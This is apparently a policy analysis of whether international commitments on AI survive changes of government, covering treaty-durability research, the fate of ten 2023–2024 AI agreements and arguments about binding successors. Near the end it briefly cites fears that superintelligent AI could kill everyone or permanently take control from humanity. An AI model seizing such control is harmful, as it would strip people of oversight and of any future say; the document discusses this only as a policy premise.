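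The United States, for example, provided food aid to Taiwan under a series of short agreements, each with its own list of goods and quantities. One was made in August 1960, under Eisenhower, and the next in June 1964, under Johnson, so the arrangement survived a change of party in the White House. On Nyarko's measure, each agreement would still count as having ended.

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas to keep prices stable and had an end date. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to expand. Koremenos argues that the limited term made the deal possible because every country knew it could bargain again. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

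AI is at least as unpredictable as the coffee trade, so by this reasoning a good AI agreement might run for three years before being revised. But a renewal date also makes it easy for a government that opposes the agreement to leave, since it can let the agreement lapse without breaking a promise or sending notice. Coffee producers and food-aid recipients had strong commercial reasons to renegotiate. Members of an AI agreement need some comparable benefit, such as access to partners' test results, to keep renewing it.

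Nyarko's defence, according to Swaine's *Samsons or Methuselahs?* (2019), is that doubts about reliability may affect the expiry date governments choose. A partner that distrusted Washington might prefer a short deal. That is plausible, but the list of agreements in force cannot show how often it happens. Nyarko could answer Koremenos more fully by comparing only agreements with similar planned durations.

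In the published article, Cohen notes that agreements Congress approved after the negotiations may last about as long as treaties, while those it authorised in advance tend to end sooner. Advance authority is convenient for short agreements, because officials can replace them without another vote. Whether legislators voted on the particular agreement, or whether anyone expected it to be permanent, may therefore matter more than the Senate's two-thirds requirement. Congress has approved so few agreements after negotiation that the comparison is not very reliable.

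### Agreements that stay on the list

Even if no agreements had planned endings, the State Department's list would be an imperfect measure of reliability because, as Swaine points out, it does not give the reason an agreement ended. The United States may have withdrawn, the partner may have left, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one. If two AI institutes replaced a weak agreement on sharing tests with a strict one, the weak one would count as a failure.

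Conversely, an agreement can stay on the list after governments have broken or forgotten it. Swaine calls the forgotten ones "zombie pacts". The UN climate convention would have counted as a surviving American treaty throughout 2025, although the United States had stopped complying with it.

Treaties may fall into disuse more often than executive agreements, which would distort the comparison. If a treaty is harder or more embarrassing to leave, a government that has lost interest in it has more reason to stay in it and do nothing. Treaties would then look more reliable than executive agreements partly because governments neglect them instead of ending them.

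Nyarko's measure also favours shallow promises. Koremenos gives the example of the UN convention against racial discrimination, which the United States ratified with no end date. She considers it vaguer than the coffee agreements, which had real effects on trade but have since ended.

### Who chooses the form

The dispute over cause depends on how presidents choose which agreements to make treaties. Nyarko reviews three earlier studies with different answers. Lawrence Margolis, who studied agreements from 1943 to 1977, concluded that presidents avoid the Senate when they lack support there. Lisa Martin examined 4,953 agreements from 1980 to 1999 and found that presidents used treaties for more valuable relationships, such as those with richer countries. Hathaway found that the choice mostly followed habit, with some subjects traditionally going to the Senate and others not.

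If Martin is right, treaties may last because the relationships behind them are worth keeping, rather than because of their legal form. Nyarko's controls for partner country and subject partly account for this. Adding the subject controls did not change the estimate much, so unmeasured differences within a subject would have to be larger than the measured differences between subjects to explain the whole result. That makes selection alone a less likely explanation, though two defence agreements with the same ally can still differ greatly in importance.

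Whether an agreement goes to the Senate as a treaty often has more to do with legal caution than with the importance of the promise. Treaties make up 94% of extradition agreements, probably because lawyers doubt that a president can hand a person over to another country without one. They make up 17% of human-rights agreements and only 1% of defence agreements.

Nyarko prefers Martin's explanation that a treaty is a costly signal, and tested it by dividing the agreements by how much support the president had in the Senate. A treaty's hazard was about 27% of an executive agreement's when support was weak and about 31% when it was strong. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is small, and Nyarko calls the evidence preliminary because no president in the period could have ratified a treaty with only one party's votes.

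This explanation also relies on selection. If treaties last because committed presidents choose them, persuading a reluctant president to use one will not make that president more committed. A partner could still learn from a president's choice of a treaty. But insisting on ratification would help restrain a later president only through the other effects of a Senate vote, such as giving legislators a stake in the outcome.

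Treaties could also come to be seen as serious promises through habit alone. Nyarko compares a treaty to a child's "pinky swear", which other children trust because the child usually keeps it. On this view, presidents try to preserve the treaty's reputation so that they can use it when the stakes are high. But this would restrain a hostile successor only if that successor valued the reputation too. And if every president felt obliged to seek a treaty to look serious, governments would face the political difficulty of ratification without learning much from it.

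The president often does not choose an agreement's legal form. Swaine recounts that senators insisted on treaty form for SALT II, the 1979 nuclear arms agreement with the Soviet Union, and again for an arms agreement with Russia under President George W. Bush. The Bush administration had first proposed non-binding pledges. Russia demanded a binding agreement, but it was senators who demanded a Senate vote.

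Swaine thinks foreign governments rarely insist on Senate approval, though the Philippines did when it negotiated over American military bases. A government negotiating an AI agreement with the United States might reasonably press for a binding text, as Russia did, and let the president and Congress decide how to approve it. If it waits for a Senate vote, it could lose the agreement, and the evidence is mixed on whether the vote itself makes an agreement last longer.

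Presidents may submit agreements to the Senate mainly when they can accept losing the vote. Cohen compares three prominent agreements from the Obama years. Only the convention on the rights of people with disabilities went to the Senate as a treaty, and its supporters presented it as matching existing American law. The Paris Agreement and the Iran nuclear deal mattered more to the White House. If other presidents behave the same way, some treaties last because they require the country to change very little.

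### Hathaway's case for approval by both houses

Hathaway argues that treaties are less reliable than congressional-executive agreements. Many treaties have no effect in American courts until majorities in both houses of Congress pass a separate law to carry them out. A president can therefore ratify a treaty and then fail to get the law passed, or stop trying. Congress can approve a congressional-executive agreement and change domestic law in the same act. Hathaway also thinks presidents would find it harder to withdraw from such an agreement on their own, but Bradley disputes this.

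The gap between ratifying an agreement and carrying it out could be serious for AI. Suppose the United States promised in a treaty that its developers would let foreign institutes test their most powerful models. If the Senate approved the treaty but Congress passed no law to implement it, the country would owe its partners access that it had no legal power to make companies give. A new government could then leave the promise unfulfilled without withdrawing from the treaty, by not passing the law.

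Hathaway's argument concerns agreements that both houses approve after negotiation. Nyarko found that treaties outlasted executive agreements, but this is weak evidence against Hathaway because few of the executive agreements in the data are of that kind. Nearly all rest on authority that Congress gave in advance, sometimes decades earlier, so no legislator needed to defend the particular text. The published article found that the few agreements that do fit Hathaway's argument were about as durable as treaties.

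The data also do not test Hathaway's point about domestic law. Swaine observes that a treaty can stay in force even if Congress has not passed the law needed to carry it out. Hathaway could therefore be right that treaties are easier to neglect, even though they stay on the State Department's list longer.

For an AI agreement that needs new American law, a single act of Congress seems better than a treaty. It requires fewer votes and imposes duties on companies immediately, and there is no evidence in Nyarko's study that it would end sooner. A Senate treaty has a clearer advantage when the agreement needs no new law, the votes are available, and partner countries would value a bipartisan vote.

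### Pledges, executive orders and alliances

Nyarko's data contain no voluntary pledges, the form most AI commitments take, because the general reporting rules for legal agreements do not cover political ones (Congressional Research Service, 2015). The 1.7% hazard therefore describes binding executive agreements, most of which Congress had authorised, and is probably too low for a summit declaration.

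The data also end in 2012. Cohen notes that by May 2019 the first Trump administration had left, or announced it would leave, agreements of several legal forms, including a Senate-approved treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles. A few famous exits cannot show that form has no effect on average, but a partner that relied on the averages from 1982 to 2012 would have underestimated the risk of withdrawal.

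Executive orders are domestic instructions, but presidents sometimes use them to carry out international promises, so they offer a rough comparison for measures that a president takes alone. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Sharece Thrower (2017) followed American executive orders from 1937 to 2013 and found that presidents were more likely to revoke an order when their views were further from those of the president who issued it. An AI pledge that rests on an order is therefore more at risk under a successor who disagrees with the president who issued it.

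Research on military alliances compares only formal commitments. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) examines how bilateral alliances ended between 1919 and 1989. It separates violations from other endings, so its measure is closer to reliability than Nyarko's. Non-democracies were more likely to violate an alliance after a new leader came to power with support from different social groups than the previous leader, but such a change did not have the same effect in democracies.

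That is encouraging for agreements among democracies, and it suggests that a change of leader matters mainly when the new leader depends on different groups for support. But the study ends in 1989, before Republicans and Democrats moved so far apart on foreign policy. Alliances also have armies, bases and defence industries to sustain them, while an AI agreement may have only a small office. The most useful lesson for a country with a partner in an AI agreement is to ask which groups support the partner's likely next government and whether any of them would lose if the commitment were reversed.

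### Combining several instruments

Governments can back a commitment with several anchors, meaning separate laws, bodies or agreements that each keep some of the work going. Suppose three anchors each have a 40% chance of surviving a hostile government. If they fail independently, the chance that all three disappear is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the chance that at least one survives is about 78%. If all three depend on the same decision, that chance is 40%, the same as with a single anchor.

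Most real cases fall between these extremes. In the table, one sweeping decision ends all three anchors with the probability shown, and otherwise they fail independently. Each anchor's overall chance of surviving is still 40%.

| Chance of a decision that ends all three | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|
| 0% | 78% |
| 30% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% |

Adding more anchors of the same kind helps little when a government is likely to end them all in one decision. If the probability of that decision is 50%, even a hundred anchors could not raise the chance of survival above 50%. Adding an anchor that the same government cannot end helps more. With two anchors that always end together and a third that is independent of them, the chance that at least one survives is 64%.

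A president could cancel a memorandum between AI institutes, an executive order on testing and CAISI's agreements with developers all in the same week. Having all three would therefore offer little more protection than having one, even though it would look like a stronger commitment. A federal statute, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act are more independent of each other because they depend on three different legislatures, but Congress could still override the Californian law and American pressure could weaken European enforcement.

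The calculation also assumes that any one anchor is enough for the commitment to survive, which is often false. A foreign inspection might need legal permission, a working American institute to arrange it and a company willing to open its systems. If all three are necessary, and each has a 40% chance of surviving independently of the others, the chance that the inspection can go ahead is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. If all three survive or fail together, the chance is 40%. When every part is necessary, spreading the parts among separate bodies therefore makes the commitment more fragile.

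Negotiators should therefore ask what each part could still do if the others disappeared. A company's duty under the AI Act to report serious incidents is a backup, because European officials would still receive those reports if CAISI stopped sharing information. A treaty right to visit a laboratory would be much less useful without anyone to arrange the visit.

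## What became of the AI commitments of 2023 and 2024

The main studies of how long agreements last include hardly any voluntary pledges and no agreements on AI, so the commitments of 2023 and 2024 are the most direct evidence available. Choosing only famous cases would bias the sample toward reversals, which people remember better than routine cooperation. This section therefore covers the main AI commitments that governments made to one another in those two years, if at least one of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan or South Korea joined and later changed its leader.

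The United States, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Japan have all changed leaders since mid-2024. Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden in January 2025. Britain replaced a Conservative government with a Labour one in July 2024, and Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister in 2026. South Koreans elected an opposition candidate, Lee Jae-myung, in June 2025. Canada changed prime minister in March 2025 and Japan in October 2024 and October 2025, but the same party kept leading the government in each country.

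The sample leaves out promises by companies and UN General Assembly resolutions, which recommend action to all members. It also leaves out smaller bilateral deals, such as Britain's memorandum with Singapore, because little is public about what followed. Leaving out these deals may make the record look better than it is, since a government can forget an obscure agreement without anyone noticing.

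| Commitment | Form | Turnover it met | Formally standing? | Staff and money? | Governments still acting on it? | Same content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led declaration on military AI, February 2023 | Declaration | All five | Apparently | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Summit texts on military AI, February 2023 and September 2024 | Declarations | All five | Yes | No permanent body | Four of the five endorsed a follow-up; the US did not | Mostly |
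| G7 code for AI developers, October 2023 | Voluntary code | US, UK, Canada, Japan | Yes | Yes, at the OECD | Yes | Mostly |
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | Declaration | All five | Yes | Only for an expert report | Partly | No, later summits moved away from safety |
| US–UK agreement on testing models, April 2024 | Memorandum | US, UK | Apparently | Yes | Yes, with an interruption in 2026 | Narrower |
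| Seoul declaration, May 2024 | Declaration | All five | Yes | Only through AI institutes | Partly | No, later summits moved away from safety |
| UK–Canada partnership on AI safety, May 2024 | Non-binding partnership | UK, Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Wider |
| Council of Europe AI convention, September 2024 | Treaty | US, UK | Signed, not yet in force | Yes, at the Council of Europe | Neither has ratified | Yes |
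| US–China statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Matching summaries | US | Apparently | None | Unclear | Wider but looser |
| Network of AI institutes, November 2024 | Mission statement | All five | Yes | Yes, at members' institutes | Yes | Narrower |

No government appears to have formally withdrawn from any of the ten commitments, but the content of six has changed noticeably. For a seventh, the US-led declaration on military AI, people outside government cannot easily tell whether officials are still acting on it.

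### Biden's executive order

The best-known reversal of the period, the rescission of President Biden's executive order on AI, is missing from the table because the order was a domestic measure. Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, and it gave American promises abroad some backing at home. The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* lists its main parts as general principles, a duty on developers to share information about the safety of their models, instructions to agencies to study the risks, and protections for workers and consumers.

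President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Days later, the revocation's full effect was still unclear, according to The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025). It did not automatically cancel the work agencies had done over more than a year of carrying out the order. A second order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, required Trump's advisers to review all of that work. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of "global AI dominance", and could keep the rest.

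Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations thought the administration could trim Biden's measures, replace them, or repeal them without replacing them. It did all three with different parts of the order. The developers' duty to report lapsed, as AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* records, and nothing replaced it. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued new versions of two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The AI Safety Institute stayed open and later became CAISI.

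NIST also kept working on its guide to managing AI risks. This is weak evidence that the order lasted, because the guide was older than the order and Congress had asked for it in a 2020 law. Trump's AI action plan of July 2025 called for removing the guide's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

On his first day in office, Trump left some of Biden's AI measures in place, including a January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, as the law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO*. He later revoked that order too, in July, when he issued an order to speed up permits for data centres.

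Before Trump's second inauguration, an article in Just Security predicted that change might be "more evolutionary than revolutionary", because agencies had built up procedures that would be hard to dismantle and many of Biden's rules extended orders that Trump had signed in 2019 and 2020. The forecast was about right for the government's own use of AI but wrong about the duty on private developers, which lost its basis as soon as Trump revoked Biden's order.

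Part of that duty may be coming back. On 9 October 2026, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). A report after an incident is less useful to a partner than a safety test before release. The American government went more than 20 months without requiring either.

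### Who signed the four summit declarations

According to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), the New Delhi summit was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley and continued in Seoul and Paris, and the first in the Global South.

| Summit | Signatories | US | UK | Canada, Japan, South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
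| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders' declaration) | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Press reports differ on how many countries initially signed the New Delhi Declaration. ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88, while India's IT minister counted 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala signed later, bringing the total to 91 (The Free Press Journal, *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration*, 2026).

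The subject of the summit declarations changed between Bletchley and Delhi, although the number of signatures recovered completely after the United States and Britain declined to sign in Paris. The Bletchley declaration warned that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". By the Paris summit, as Fuelle and Lang (2025) recount in *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*, President Macron was calling for "innovation and acceleration" and Vice President Vance was dismissing "hand-wringing about safety". The Delhi declaration has seven themes, which its hosts called chakras. Its emphasis on cooperation, efficient AI and a fair division of the benefits made it easier to get 91 signatures.

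The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement for different reasons. The Trump administration objected to the emphasis on safety and regulation. The British government said the text was not clear enough on global governance and did too little about national security. Neither government broke its Bletchley promises by turning down a new statement, although both were leaving a process that their predecessors had helped to start.

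The scientific report commissioned at the Bletchley summit has kept to the original subject, the safety of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the report, and staff from Britain's AI Security Institute support it. A second full edition came out in February 2026.

### The US–UK testing agreement and the deals that followed

In April 2024 the American and British AI institutes signed what ITU calls the first formal partnership of its kind. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), they intended to develop a common approach to evaluating models, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, do research together, explore staff exchanges and share information.

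The Conservative government that signed it lost office three months later. The institutes still published joint tests of an Anthropic model in November 2024 and an OpenAI model in December, so the most specific promise survived the change of party in London. The change of government in Washington looked more dangerous. That December, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, expected a "starkly" different American approach to regulation, and Just Security warned that the institutes' cooperation might suffer.

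Instead the new American government took over the partnership. In September 2025 Trump and Starmer signed a Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. According to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the institutes' work. The clause on the institutes in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* gives them a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation" and covers measurement, standards, the abilities of the most advanced models and staff exchanges. It does not mention safety or joint tests. But the memorandum leaves existing agreements between the two governments unaffected, so the 2024 promises apparently still stand.

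The 2025 deal has fared worse than the modest agreement it was meant to strengthen. It creates no legal obligations and commits no money. Either government can end it with 180 days' notice, but the United States did not need to give notice, because the deal takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement. In December 2025 American officials suspended it after pressing Britain for trade concessions (Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025)). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that Britain had to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks first (Asharq Al-Awsat's *UK Looks to Restart Cooperation after US Suspends Tech Deal* (2025)).

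The deal was suspended because it was linked to trade, not because of a change of government, as both leaders who had signed it were still in office. The link gave each side something to bargain with, but it also meant that a dispute over farm products or digital taxes could stop work on AI. Talks restarted in early 2026, but in October *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) still described the revival as partial. By then companies had abandoned some of the £31 billion of investments they had announced with the deal.

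The institutes carried on during the dispute and published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the American government had tested them, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An American official explained that "they're American companies" and that the government wanted to secure its own systems first. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model.

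The request did not clearly break either memorandum. The only joint test mentioned in the official summary of the 2024 agreement is on a model that was already public, and the 2025 text contains no promise of access to models. Britain got its early access from the companies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute has no legal power to demand models and depends on the developers' goodwill. A partner that wants to see models before release should therefore get a written promise of access from both the companies and their government.

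By 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, just over two weeks after it became public. Other cooperation had grown. In the same month as the request, the two defence ministries announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems (Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026)). The two countries were also about to sign agreements combining AI, computing and fusion research, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026). Ministers could therefore have truthfully said that the relationship was stronger than ever, even though their testers were still waiting for a model.

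### Military AI

Two sets of promises on military AI began at the same summit in The Hague in February 2023 but have separate histories. The United States wrote one, a declaration, and invited others to endorse it. The Netherlands and South Korea started the other, a series of summit texts.

Support for the American declaration grew quickly. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) reports 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023, and Vergun (2023), *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, reports 47 later that month. The total eventually passed 50, and the endorsers held working meetings. The text, posted on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, calls on armed forces to respect international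 humanitarian law and to use AI within a responsible human chain of command. Much of this restates existing law. It is hard to establish what has happened to the declaration since January 2025. The Trump administration does not seem to have renounced it, but public signs of further work are scarce.

More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the text of the first REAIM summit in 2023. More than 60 endorsed the second summit's text in Seoul in September 2024, including the United States but not China. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither country endorsed the text. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) counted 40 endorsers among the 85 states that attended. The list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since grown to 45 and includes Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea.

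The American decision not to sign may have led to fewer countries signing. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made other countries hesitate to sign (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). RSIS adds that the process had lost some momentum because the summit, originally due in 2025, was delayed, so American policy was not the only cause.

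The third text also left out the most demanding proposals. These came from an expert commission linked to the summits, which had recommended a permanent dialogue, a network of experts and a binding agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. In 2025 every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese leaders had affirmed human control of such weapons only a year earlier, so both governments seem more willing to state the principle themselves than to accept other countries' wording of it.

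RSIS argues that the process can survive without the superpowers because the Netherlands and South Korea created it and can keep leading it. The two countries sponsored General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, and the second called for three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026. But the A Coruña summit ended without a host or date for a fourth summit.

### Turnover in Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea

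The UK–Canada partnership is the clearest case of survival in the sample. Rishi Sunak's and Justin Trudeau's governments announced it in May 2024, and their successors renewed it on 13 October 2026, after one change of party and two further changes of prime minister. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two institutes will hold regular exchanges on new AI abilities and risks, work on common security standards and pass sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes both countries.

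The renewal is still a light commitment, since after more than two years the governments promise only to "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They also had good reasons to stay close, because both had lost access to American models in June and Britain had lost it again in September. The partnership might have been less attractive without those losses.

South Korea did not withdraw from anything in the sample after power changed parties. Under President Lee it endorsed the Delhi and A Coruña texts, sponsored the 2025 resolution on military AI and hosted the network of AI institutes in July 2026. Japan also endorsed both texts and signed the Paris Call. The evidence from Japan is weaker because it consists largely of signatures, which require little of a government, and because the Liberal Democratic Party led the country throughout.

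Outside the United States, Britain comes closest to a reversal. Within days of refusing to sign the summit declaration in Paris, the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Fuelle and Lang read this as a move towards national-security risks and away from wider dangers to society. But the institute kept its staff and its access to most new models, and Britain resumed signing summit declarations a year later.

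A new government therefore need not reverse its predecessor's AI commitments, even if it comes from a rival party. Labour and Korea's Democratic Party did not object to their predecessors' AI promises, whereas Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order. Partners can learn more about whether a commitment will last from what the opposition says about it than from the opposition's lead in the polls.

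### Repeal and renaming

Five of the ten commitments continued under a new name, which was much more common than formal repeal. The network of institutes and the UK–Canada partnership both dropped "safety" from their titles, and the US–UK partnership was given a "refocused" mission. The Bletchley and Seoul declarations belong to a series of summits whose name changed from "safety" to "action" and then to "impact". Trump formally repealed two of Biden's executive orders, but these are outside the sample.

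Trump had to revoke Biden's 2023 order to lift the duties it imposed on companies, whereas a government can simply ignore a declaration. If more AI commitments had been binding, there would probably have been more formal exits. The number of formal exits therefore does not show that pledges are safer than laws.

A partner can also learn little about a policy from its new name. The UK–Canada partnership and the summits both changed their titles, but the partnership took on more work while the summits gave up most of their original subject. A partner can learn more by listing the tasks in the first agreement and checking which ones officials still perform. Officials still carry out the joint tests in the US–UK agreement, and the interruption of September 2026 affected early access, which the agreement had never promised.

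### How much ten cases can prove

The lack of formal withdrawals from the ten commitments is only weak evidence that withdrawal is rare. Even if each commitment independently had a 26% chance of ending in withdrawal, there would be about a one in 20 chance of seeing none among ten (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The ten cases are also not independent. President Trump's return affected all of them except the UK–Canada partnership, so his administration's general attitude to AI may have decided most of the results. If the ten cases amount to about three independent trials, the withdrawal rate could be as high as 63% by the same reasoning. The period is also short, since the newest commitments in the table are two years old and the Trump administration has two more years in which to leave them.

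The table also cannot settle the dispute about legal form. Nine of the ten commitments are non-binding, and the only treaty is not yet in force, so no government has had the chance to break it. No American statute backs any of the ten, and none is a congressional-executive agreement.

Having permanent staff seems to have mattered more than any difference in form. The G7 code, the US–UK and UK–Canada partnerships and the network all gave continuing technical work to an institute or the OECD, and all four are still active. The five declarations by leaders or ministers have mostly drifted from their subject, lost American support or left little trace of activity. The part of Bletchley that has lasted best is the report, which has its own staff. Some of this contrast arises only because institutes publish their work, which leaves evidence that they are still doing it. Governments may also have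 assigned staff to the tasks that were already the least controversial.

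## Whether a government should bind its successors on AI

Most of the proposed remedies assume that an AI commitment is better if it lasts. President Trump told voters he would revoke Biden's order on AI before he did so, and some critics would argue that a commitment strong enough to stop him would have overridden the voters' choice. Other critics object on practical grounds, because a ten-year commitment may, for most of that time, regulate a kind of AI that nobody builds any more.

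### The democratic objection

The democratic argument against binding successors is that voters give a government authority only until the next election. If they replace it, they are entitled to change its policies too. A commitment designed to survive the change takes away part of that choice, so on this view a government should avoid making one unless it has an unusually good reason.

American constitutional law contains a similar rule, that one legislature may not bind the next. In *Legislative Entrenchment*, Posner and Vermeule (2002) argue for abandoning it. They imagine a law that bans bicycles from a park and adds that only a two-thirds majority can repeal the ban. Critics say this is unfair to a later majority that wants to cycle. They reply that if the first legislature had instead replaced the park's smooth paths with gravel, a later majority would have to pay for new paths before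 it could cycle, yet nobody wants to forbid legislatures from making that kind of change.

Posner and Vermeule also dispute the premise that a government's authority ends with its term. A company's directors can sign contracts that outlast them, and Congress can buy land that the public will still own after the next election. If a legislature's authority ended at the election, all its laws should lapse that day.

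They add that a government gains from being able to bind its successors. Lenders may charge it less interest if a later government would need a supermajority to repudiate the debt. A government that cannot make a credible promise may resort to something worse. For instance, it might station troops abroad to show an adversary its resolve, when its successors would have preferred a protected military budget. Similarly, a government whose promises on AI nobody believed might have to move its largest data centres to another country as a guarantee, a move its successors would find very hard to undo.

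These arguments show that governments routinely bind later voters, but not that doing so is harmless. A majority that dislikes gravel can pay for paving, but it may never get the votes to change an entrenched law. Posner and Vermeule reply that a reckless government can already do lasting damage in other ways, such as selling public land cheaply. This offers little reassurance about AI, which a well-meaning government may simply misunderstand. Posner and Vermeule accept that later legislators may know more, and say that this drawback must be weighed against the benefits of binding them in each case. They take no position on whether the Senate should be able to bind later majorities on treaties.

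Governments can usually constrain their successors without an unrepealable law. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) describes less visible methods. One is to create a policy that builds its own support, as Franklin Roosevelt did with Social Security, the American state pension, so that "no damn politician" could scrap it. Another is to hand decisions to courts, agencies or international bodies that a successor does not control. The Basel Accords on banking were doubly protected, because the central banks that agreed on the rules were insulated from politics and breaking an international agreement would also have been politically damaging.

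Licensing private auditors and relying on an international secretariat would work the same way for AI. Levinson and Sachs see no reason to think these methods are less harmful than formal ones. They are just harder to identify, because almost any policy helps somebody politically.

Informal methods can also distort the policy itself. Levinson and Sachs give the example of a carbon tax, which may be more efficient than a market in emissions permits. A government worried about its successor might still choose the market, because companies that own permits will fight to protect their value. Similarly, a government might require paid private audits of AI because the auditors would defend the requirement, even if a public laboratory would find more faults. On democratic grounds, a treaty has an advantage over informal methods because its text is public and usually includes a procedure for withdrawal.

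### The objection that AI changes too fast

The practical argument against binding successors is that rules on AI usually describe the technology of the day. That technology changes quickly, while changing an international rule requires several governments to agree. A lasting rule will therefore probably become a bad one, and a government that cannot withdraw will have to keep following it.

Many proposed rules depend on how much computation goes into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By 2025 there were about 30, according to the American research group MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in its *Summary* (2026) of a proposed agreement to halt the most dangerous AI development. A rule written in 2023 with that threshold, to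 cover one exceptional model, would have covered much of the industry two years later.

A fixed threshold can also become too lax. The full proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. But developers keep improving their algorithms and data, so the same computation produces a more capable model each year. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, a run at the limit would achieve what takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, which is more than was used to train DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). The treaty would then allow models it was written to prevent, which is one reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms.

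As with laws on AI institutes, the speed of change in AI is a stronger practical argument against fixing technical details than against binding successors to general duties, such as warning partners about a dangerous accident. It is a good reason to make the details easy to revise, but a weaker reason to let the whole commitment lapse.

### Whether binding limits would cost the United States its lead

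In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that the United States should discuss AI safety with other countries but accept no formally binding limits on its industry. In their view, the country gains wealth and security from leading in AI, and rivals would use any American restraint to catch up with or overtake it. They expect states to cheat when their security is at stake. Inspectors can monitor nuclear weapons because the components are scarce, but training AI is getting cheaper, and monitoring it would require access to code and data that competitors are unlikely to give.

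Scher and colleagues want binding limits but concede that their agreement would give up the American lead. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They differ from McBride and Thierer on verification. They think governments could track the thousands of specialised chips that advanced training requires, because so few companies can make them.

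The fear of losing a lead in AI is mainly an objection to how much a commitment restricts a country, rather than how long it lasts. Even a two-year limit would set a country back if rivals ignored it, while a permanent promise to answer an emergency line would barely affect its position. Fear of losing the lead can also be a reason to want durable commitments, since an American government that accepted limits would want China's promise to last.

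### When binding a successor may be justified

Supporters of lasting limits reply that some mistakes are permanent. If a limit on AI proves unnecessary, a later government can lift it. But Scher and colleagues fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity. Either outcome would leave later voters with nothing to decide. Levinson and Sachs recount that the legal scholar Richard Lazarus made a similar case for protecting climate laws from repeal.

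How far this justifies a limit depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which is disputed. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. McBride and Thierer think such fears are overblown. Limits can also do permanent harm, since people may die of diseases that a more capable AI would have helped to cure. Most existing AI commitments, such as staff exchanges, would not prevent a catastrophe by themselves, so the risk of extinction is a poor reason to bind a successor to them.

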